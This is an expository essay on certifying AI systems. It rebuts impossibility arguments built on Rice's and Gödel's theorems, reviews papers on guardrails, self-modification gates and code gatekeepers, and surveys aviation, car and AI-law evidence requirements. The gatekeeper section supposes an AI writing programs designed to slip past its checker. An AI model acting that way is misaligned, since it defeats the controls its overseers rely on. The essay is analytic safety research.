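Some papers argue that nobody can ever certify an advanced AI system, even with faster computers and AI that is better at writing proofs. Most of these arguments rely on Rice's theorem (1953) or Gödel's incompleteness theorem (1931). These theorems limit methods that must work for every program or prove or disprove every statement, whereas a certificate covers one system in a stated domain.

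### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on what the program does. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program $M$ and input $w$, whether $M$ eventually stops when run on $w$. Suppose there were a perfect safety checker for driving programs. For any $M$ and $w$, one could give it this program: "Run $M$ on $w$. If it ever stops, answer 'go' whenever a person is in the lane." This program is unsafe exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

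The impossibility theorems rule out a single checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to answer "stop" will never answer "go". No algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever crashes, but Claude proved that 239 entry points of real libraries never crash. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) also says that limits on guarantees for all inputs do not make every individual case unsolvable.

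*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. This method gives infinitely many systems with proven properties. Today's large models are closer to the arbitrary programs in Rice's theorem, because training sets their weights without regard to whether the resulting model's properties can be proven.

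*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the stronger claim that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a system able to run arbitrary programs is undecidable. But undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions, so this doesn't rule out answering the question for one system. The paper also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that, under any suitable set of axioms, some safe systems can't be proved safe. That doesn't show that a particular system is one of them, and stronger axioms might make a proof possible.

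### A fixed network is a finite object

A network that takes $L$ bits of input has $2^L$ possible inputs and finishes each run after a fixed number of operations. As Melo and colleagues note, one could in principle run it on every input and check every answer. Checking the stop-or-go model is therefore decidable, although it has far too many possible images for anyone to check them all. The NP-completeness of network verification also concerns how much computation is needed, not whether the problem is decidable.

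*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. It works out where the problem of determining whether a transformer accepts at least one text becomes undecidable. If "accept" stands for an unsafe output, this is a basic safety question.

| Texts allowed | Numbers inside the network | Decidable? | Worst-case difficulty |
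|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | Exact | No | – |
| Any length | More bits for longer texts | No | – |
| Up to a stated length | Any computable kind | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written |
| Any length | Fixed number of bits | Yes | At least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |

The proof of undecidability encodes a tiling puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. To do this, the network has to keep track of positions in a text of unlimited length. It can't do that with a fixed number of bits, because its position signals eventually repeat. Real models have fixed-size numbers and limited inputs, so the first two rows do not describe them. The other two rows are still discouraging. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm is fast on every instance of a NEXPTIME-hard problem, but they only suspect this of NP-complete problems. NEXPTIME-hardness,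 like NP-completeness, is about the worst case, and Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result leaves room for incomplete methods.

Undecidability can return when a model runs in a loop, for example as an agent that keeps working until it decides it has finished. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the system to stop. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) likewise notes that limits on running time and memory make behavioural questions decidable. Answering them may still be impractical, as *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out for agents that use tools. With ten tools and ten settings for each, an agent can make $10^{40}$ different sequences of 20 calls.

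Unlimited running time doesn't always prevent a proof, either. For example, the induction argument for the van's emergency brake covers a journey of any length.

### The NIST argument about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every malicious prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

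Vassilev considers a policy that blocks some prompts and a checker that verifies proofs. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block. For any number $n$, the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" is true for infinitely many blocked prompts $x$, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer.

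Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some $x$. One could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds an $x$ with a valid proof, then outputs $x$. The program needs a fixed amount of code, say $c$ bits, plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. If $c$ is a million and $n$ is two million, its length is about 1,000,021 bits. The program would therefore output $x$ with fewer than $n$ bits, which contradicts the proved statement. So for large $n$ the checker can never verify such a statement, even when it is true.

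Vassilev concludes from this that some malicious prompts will evade any policy. That doesn't follow, because the unprovable statements are about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, since it satisfies all the theorem's assumptions and no prompt evades it. Such a filter is useless, but the proof doesn't rely on any property that distinguishes it from a useful one. The proof also deals only with prompts that the policy already blocks.

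Vassilev's second theorem is meant to cover real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Its proof lets $n$ grow without limit, but a program only slightly longer than a prompt can output it by storing a copy, so the statement becomes false once $n$ is much larger than the longest prompt. At four characters per token, a prompt of a million tokens has about 32 million bits. If the guardrail is a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the search program must contain about 16 billion bits, unless someone can compress the network. Without such compression, the contradiction requires an $n$ so large that no statement of this kind is true.

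Vassilev proved a limit on universal verifiers of statements about program length. The proof does not establish the announced claim that some prompt will get past any fixed set of guardrails, and it doesn't limit what someone can prove about one deployed model.

NIST uses the result to argue for continuous monitoring, with red teams that look for new attacks, regular guardrail updates, and plans to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks too expensive for attackers. This is good advice, but experience supports it better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. The theorem gives no estimate of how many successful attacks exist or how hard they are to find.

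### Complex behaviour that nobody can certify

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work but is about whether a system's individual actions comply with a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Here $x$ records the input, output and policy for one interaction, and $P(x)$ means that the output complies with the policy.

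Hasan assumes that for infinitely many lengths $m$, at least a fixed fraction $2^{-d}$ of all $m$-bit strings comply. Fewer than $2^{m-d}$ strings have a complexity below $m-d$, so some compliant strings must be at least that complex. Chaitin's search argument then shows that, for large enough $n$, a sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \ \text{ and } \ K(x) > n.$$

This theorem is correct, but the unprovable half is again the statement about program length. Hasan's corollary drops that half and wrongly concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. Suppose, for example, that a record complies exactly when its first bit is 1. Half of all strings comply, so the assumption holds with $d = 1$, and compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex. A verifier can certify them all by reading the first bit. Similarly, checking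 that the van braked when its sensor reading was below 18.1 metres is no harder if the camera recorded a complicated street.

Hasan recommends attaching to each output a proof of compliance that a simple checker can verify. This is sensible, but it would not help if the corollary were true, because some compliant outputs would have no proof in the system to attach. The theorem limits a universal verifier that must also prove how complex things are, which no safety certificate has to do.

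### Gates for systems that modify themselves

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a different problem, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of the $\delta_n$ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of the $t_n$ to be infinite, so that the system keeps improving.

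The gate is a classifier that sees some features of each change, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. Let $P^-$ be the distribution of unsafe changes, $A$ the region that the gate accepts, and $R$ the probability density of safe changes divided by that of unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for a suitable $\alpha > 1$

$$t_n = \int_A R \, dP^- \;\le\; \left(\int R^{\alpha}\, dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} \delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

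The first factor is a constant. If the risk falls as $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 2/3, then $t_n$ falls at least as fast as $n^{-4/3}$, and its sum is finite. The expected number of accepted improvements is therefore finite too.

Scrivens acknowledges that this can fail if the risk falls more slowly. With $\delta_n$ proportional to $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, the total risk is still finite, but the best classifier may accept improvements forever. A second theorem avoids this problem by limiting the number of acceptances over $N$ steps. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, and the $\delta_n$ add up to $B$, the limit is

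$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big).$$

With a million steps, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, a classifier can accept about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, assuming it accepts half of the safe changes. The classifier's limit depends heavily on $\Delta$. It rises to about 600,000 when $\Delta$ is 5 standard deviations. Scrivens reports $\Delta$ below 0.1 for three physical systems, which would limit the classifier to fewer than two acceptances.

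The paper also shows how a verifier can escape the limit. Suppose the current weights $\theta_0$ keep a robot at least a distance $m$ from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios, and changing the weights by one unit moves its path by at most $L$. The gate then accepts new weights $\theta$ only if

$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path moves by less than $m$, so the robot can't hit anything in those scenarios. The gate accepts some safe changes and no unsafe ones.

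Scrivens concludes that gates should verify changes instead of classifying them. But the verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, based on one feature, the distance from $\theta_0$. It escapes the theorem because all changes within the allowed distance are safe, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. A classifier using the same feature could do equally well. Escaping the theorem depends on having a feature that identifies a region containing only safe changes, and a proof is one way to find one.

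Scrivens discusses the objection that the verifier's zero error rate depends on $L$, and so may be as uncertain as a classifier's low error rate. Scrivens replies that a classifier's errors are unavoidable when the distributions overlap, whereas engineers can check and improve an estimate of $L$. This reply is fair in principle, but in a test on GPT-2, Scrivens estimated $L$ from 100 random directions and multiplied it by five, which does not give a sound bound. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but this only shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5.8 percent are unsafe. The test also counted a change as safe as long as it did not make the model much worse at predicting text.

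When the permitted distance was calculated with formulas instead of estimates, it allowed about two fine-tuning steps for a model the size of Qwen-7B. To move further, the system would then need a new proof around its new weights, because any number of changes accepted within the old distance would still leave it close to its starting weights. Scrivens's theorems limit statistical classifiers over a long series of updates and do not apply to a deployed model whose weights stay fixed.

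### No finite rulebook for every program

The most relevant of these results for current AI agents comes from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). In the paper's model, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs it allows and another for programs it forbids. Every decision must come with finite evidence that a machine can check, though finding that evidence may take any amount of time. The programs can perform any computation and run for an unlimited time.

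| Requirement | Can evidence identify every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row follows from the halting problem. A gatekeeper that watches a program long enough will see any forbidden action it takes, but no finite record shows that the action will never happen. For example, a program could look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and delete a database if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but there would always be other programs like it.

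Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot clear. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook allows it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook is sound, this evidence cannot exist, because finding it would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program never performs the forbidden action. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker, by about 940 characters in Pérez-Acle's tests.

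If programs are limited to $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program in isolation for $T$ steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A much faster checker must sometimes abstain or make a mistake.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs are a poor guide to what an AI system might write, especially one trying to get past the gatekeeper.

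The theorem covers a coding agent whose programs can run on a server without a time limit, but not the stop-or-go model, which performs a fixed number of operations and gives a one-word answer. Even for the coding agent, it rules out only a gatekeeper that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A gatekeeper can still be sound if it accepts only programs that it can prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, works this way. It rejects some safe programs, which developers often have to rewrite in a simpler form.

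## What regulators accept as proof of safety

No regulator of aircraft, cars or general-purpose AI requires a mathematical proof that a learned model is safe. Regulators mostly accept evidence of how engineers built and tested the system, along with limits on where it may operate. Aviation authorities already approve ordinary flight software on much the same basis, because testing cannot demonstrate the reliability they want.

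### One failure in a billion hours

Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, any single kind of catastrophic system failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The guidance bases this limit on past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of such accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

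Engineers can work towards this target for hardware. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But software fails when a situation arises that its programmers got wrong, not because it wears out, and every copy fails in the same way.

In their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no one could measure such a low failure rate for software. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a rate of one in a billion hours with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years.

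Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. One is to record how the time between failures grows as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. But the trend would have to continue far beyond any failure rate observed in testing. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately, so that the aircraft can follow the majority. This multiplies the reliability only if the versions fail independently, and measuring how rarely two versions fail together takes as long as testing the combined system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same difficulty affects any claim that a driving model and its runtime shield almost never fail at once.

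Regulators therefore assign software a development assurance level based on the harm a failure could cause, rather than asking for a failure rate. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide. The main software standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers must, for example, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs, so aviation regulators accept proofs about programs that people wrote.

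The table shows how harm, probability target and level usually correspond, with the limits that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set for learned components in 2024. A system's design can change the level of an individual part.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Level | Learned components EASA would consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | none |
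| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | none |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | supervised learning |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | supervised or unsupervised learning |

(Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning on examples without them.)

EASA says it stops at level C because experience is limited and the higher levels lack accepted methods. Level C is also roughly where testing becomes practical. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred test units could complete in about four months.

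### Learning assurance and its mathematics

Two of the usual checks on software, tracing requirements and measuring test coverage, stop working when a model learns its behaviour from data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes both problems from the industry's perspective. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, because no single weight has a readable purpose. Coverage is the share of a program that the tests have exercised, but every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent.

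EASA responded with learning assurance, set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The evidence mainly covers the data and the training process instead of the code. An applicant defines the operational design domain, shows that the data represent it, documents the training, and measures the finished model on separate test data. The model must be frozen at the time of approval, which excludes any system that continues to learn in service.

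The concept paper does use mathematics, but mostly in a supporting role. One objective asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. The example that EASA gives limits this gap $G$, with probability $1-\delta$, by

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Suppose $d$ is a million, which is modest for a neural network. With a million examples, the bound is 0.83, which is almost useless for an error rate that can only lie between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 124 billion examples. EASA accordingly says that these bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large separate test set instead, which gives a bound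 that does not depend on the model's complexity. This is the same kind of guarantee as a certified failure rate, and it has the same weakness if the test data do not match the conditions of use.

EASA asks applicants to test robustness on edge cases, such as snow and fog for a camera, on inputs outside the design domain, and against deliberate attacks. It calls formal methods promising here but "limited to local evaluations", meaning small regions around particular inputs. It suggests, for example, using a solver to find inputs that fool the model and adding them to the training data, which can reveal failures but does not certify that there are none.

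Formal methods may have a larger role after training. Engineers usually convert a trained network to another format and adapt it to the aircraft's computer, and EASA expects that they will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that these changes preserve the model's properties. Engineers can prove that two versions of a network give nearly the same output without defining what the network should recognise, such as a pedestrian. But the proof requires a computer whose behaviour they can analyse, and EASA says that graphics processors, which usually run large models, will need their own guidance.

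### Which learned systems aviation admits

All of this remains guidance or a proposal. The main industry standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE, was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The target was June 2026 when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described the seventh draft. That draft had drawn about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. It covers only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C, and leaves out information security and human factors. An analysis of what reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would require is due in June 2027.

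Binding European rules are further away. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

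In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that covers more autonomous systems by adding reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, says that the paper covers only AI built for specific jobs and that nobody can certify artificial general intelligence at present. The post also says that the paper cautiously makes room for off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their task may be. A large general model might therefore eventually get a minor role, but nothing in these documents would allow one to fly an aircraft.

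The American approach starts from individual projects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and intends its initial approvals to cover only the learned kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the most advanced example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that performs a level D function, recommending a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA have agreed on how the company can show that the network meets the rules, but this agreement is not an approval of the finished product.

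Part of the reason for the progress is that the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can already compute the right answer for a given input. They have no such reference for a pedestrian detector. Kaulen and colleagues list aerospace networks among their competition's benchmarks, but proving a property of a benchmark network does not mean it is approved for use on an aircraft.

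Approvals have come more slowly than the industry expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the first formal European approvals should arrive by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerts as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. Neither article reports a completed approval. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work for a September conference of aviation directors listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved learned function.

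EASA says in the same summary that an AI tool may not need qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. A language model that writes proofs for a trusted proof checker seems to meet that condition. It could then help certify the conventional parts of an aircraft long before anyone approves a language model for use in flight.

### Safety cases for cars

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. For the delivery van, the broad claim might be that it injures people less often than human drivers do on the same streets. One smaller claim could rest on the proof of the braking inequality, another on the measured failure rate of the range sensor, and another on the rule that keeps the van off icy roads.

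UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case of this kind. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address, requires an independent assessment, and calls for indicators that show during operation whether the argument's claims still hold. It does not prescribe a particular technology or number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers data, training, testing and monitoring for AI in road vehicles. It also requires an argument supported by evidence. A robustness certificate could support one branch of either argument, but neither standard requires one. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

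In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal office approves a driving model before it goes on the road. States can also require permits. The European Union does approve automated driving systems, under a 2022 regulation that combines tests with audits of the manufacturer's safety management and documentation. The regulation mentions an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing that a system meets that target from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the zero-failure formula.

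Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known calculation of how far self-driving cars must be driven to show that they are safe, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

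Less serious outcomes require less driving to test. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing an equally good injury rate would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury. A commercial fleet can drive that far quickly, but some injuries will occur, if only because other drivers will hit its vehicles.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has enough miles to make such comparisons. In a 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, adjusting for where within each city the taxis drove. Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39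 to 99 percent. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Waymo later reported 91 percent fewer crashes of this kind over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

This injury record is better evidence than any published certificate for a driving system of comparable size. It counts injured people in real use, so it does not depend on a simulator resembling the street, a definition of danger in pixels, or a judge's assessment. Because the count also includes the effects of sensors, brakes, maps and remote staff, it is evidence about a taxi service and not about the network inside the car.

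Human crash data come mostly from police reports, which miss some minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report nearly every contact. This difference affects comparisons of serious crashes less. The human average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a lower crash rate than that average does not show that the car drives better than a careful person.

Even 127 million miles of driving give little evidence about a fleet's death rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a fleet just as dangerous as human drivers could plausibly record zero deaths or three.

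The result also holds only for the operational design domain in which the fleet drove. Miles in Phoenix are weak evidence about snow in Minneapolis, and miles on city streets are weak evidence about motorways. Within the domain, an average can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose one mile in a thousand takes a car past a school bus, that the car is ten times as dangerous as a human there, and that it has 80 percent fewer injuries everywhere else. If human risk is the same on every mile, the car's overall rate is

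$$0.999 \times 0.2 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.21$$

of the human rate. The fleet would report a 79 percent reduction, and the exception would be invisible. The example is not far-fetched. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. People noticed the problem from reports and video of individual buses, not from the injury rate.

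Software updates weaken the record further. Many versions drove the 127 million miles, and the current one may have driven few of them. Suppose a fleet covers two million miles a week and receives a new version every eight weeks. Each version then drives 16 million miles, enough to reveal a large rise in injuries but far short of the 275 million needed to draw conclusions about deaths. The company can use simulations and repeated tests to argue that the new version resembles the old one, but more miles driven by the old version do not strengthen that argument.

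Regulators differ in how they treat updates. In aviation, the model is frozen, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that even a change to the computer it runs on requires an analysis of which evidence the applicant must renew. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including EU members, a carmaker must check whether an update affects the properties that officials approved, and seek a new or extended approval if it does. An American company can generally send the update without asking a federal regulator, but the regulator can order a recall if the updated car is unsafe.

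### Laws for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring robustness by law. Article 15 requires a high-risk system, such as one that helps to select job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its developer must state the accuracy and how they measured it, and must take measures against manipulated inputs where appropriate. But the Act sets no certified radius, maximum failure rate or confidence level. Technical standards are meant to explain what "appropriate" requires. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, developers may assess their own compliance.

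These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For aircraft and cars, the Act's requirements enter through aviation and vehicle law instead. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

Article 15 does not cover general-purpose models as such. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. Developers of the most capable models must also run and document evaluations, including adversarial tests, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

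American states have concentrated on publication and reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits.

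| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | applies; enforceable since August 2026 | documentation; for the most capable models, evaluations and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | due December 2027 and August 2028 | risk management, stated accuracy, tests, conformity assessment |
| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | published framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
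| New York RAISE Act | takes effect 1 January 2027 | published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | takes effect at the start of 2027 | similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a mathematical certificate, though a developer could include one in its evidence. Adding such a requirement would be difficult because legislators would first have to specify harms such as help with a biological weapon, which are among the hardest to define. A law that demanded a proof today would in effect ban large models. Some people would welcome that, but it would be better to propose the ban openly than to hide it in a technical standard.

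Audits have the more modest purpose of checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people saw the results. A company can therefore pass an audit after little testing if that is all it promised. Aviation partly avoids this problem because the authority, not the manufacturer, decides what each assurance level requires.

### Can a safety case persuade without proving?

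Supporters of safety cases consider them the natural way to combine such different kinds of evidence. A checklist suits a mature technology with known hazards. A new kind of system may have hazards that no list contains, so the developer, who knows it best, should have to explain why it is safe. The format also makes assumptions visible. A critic who doubts that the van's tyres will grip can find the branch of the argument that depends on their grip and see what else would fail without it.

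Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to general-purpose models in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from incapacity is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The other arguments depend on how a model would behave in situations its developers may be unable to reproduce.

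The objection to safety cases is that a well-organised document can persuade its readers of something false. In 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that led to the loss. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since the type had flown for more than 30 years. Leveson argued in 2011 that this weakness is general, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

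Small doubts also add up in a long argument, so every step can look sound while the whole deserves little confidence. If a conclusion needs twenty independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36 percent. Few safety cases include such probabilities, and the numbers would often be guesses.

Independent reviewers help if they have access to the system and are free to reject the safety case. The standards for cars and the Illinois audits both move toward this kind of review. Machine-checked proofs help more narrowly, by saving reviewers time. A reviewer of the van might run a proof checker on the braking software in minutes, then spend weeks on the claims that no checker can settle, such as how often the range sensor misses a child in fog.
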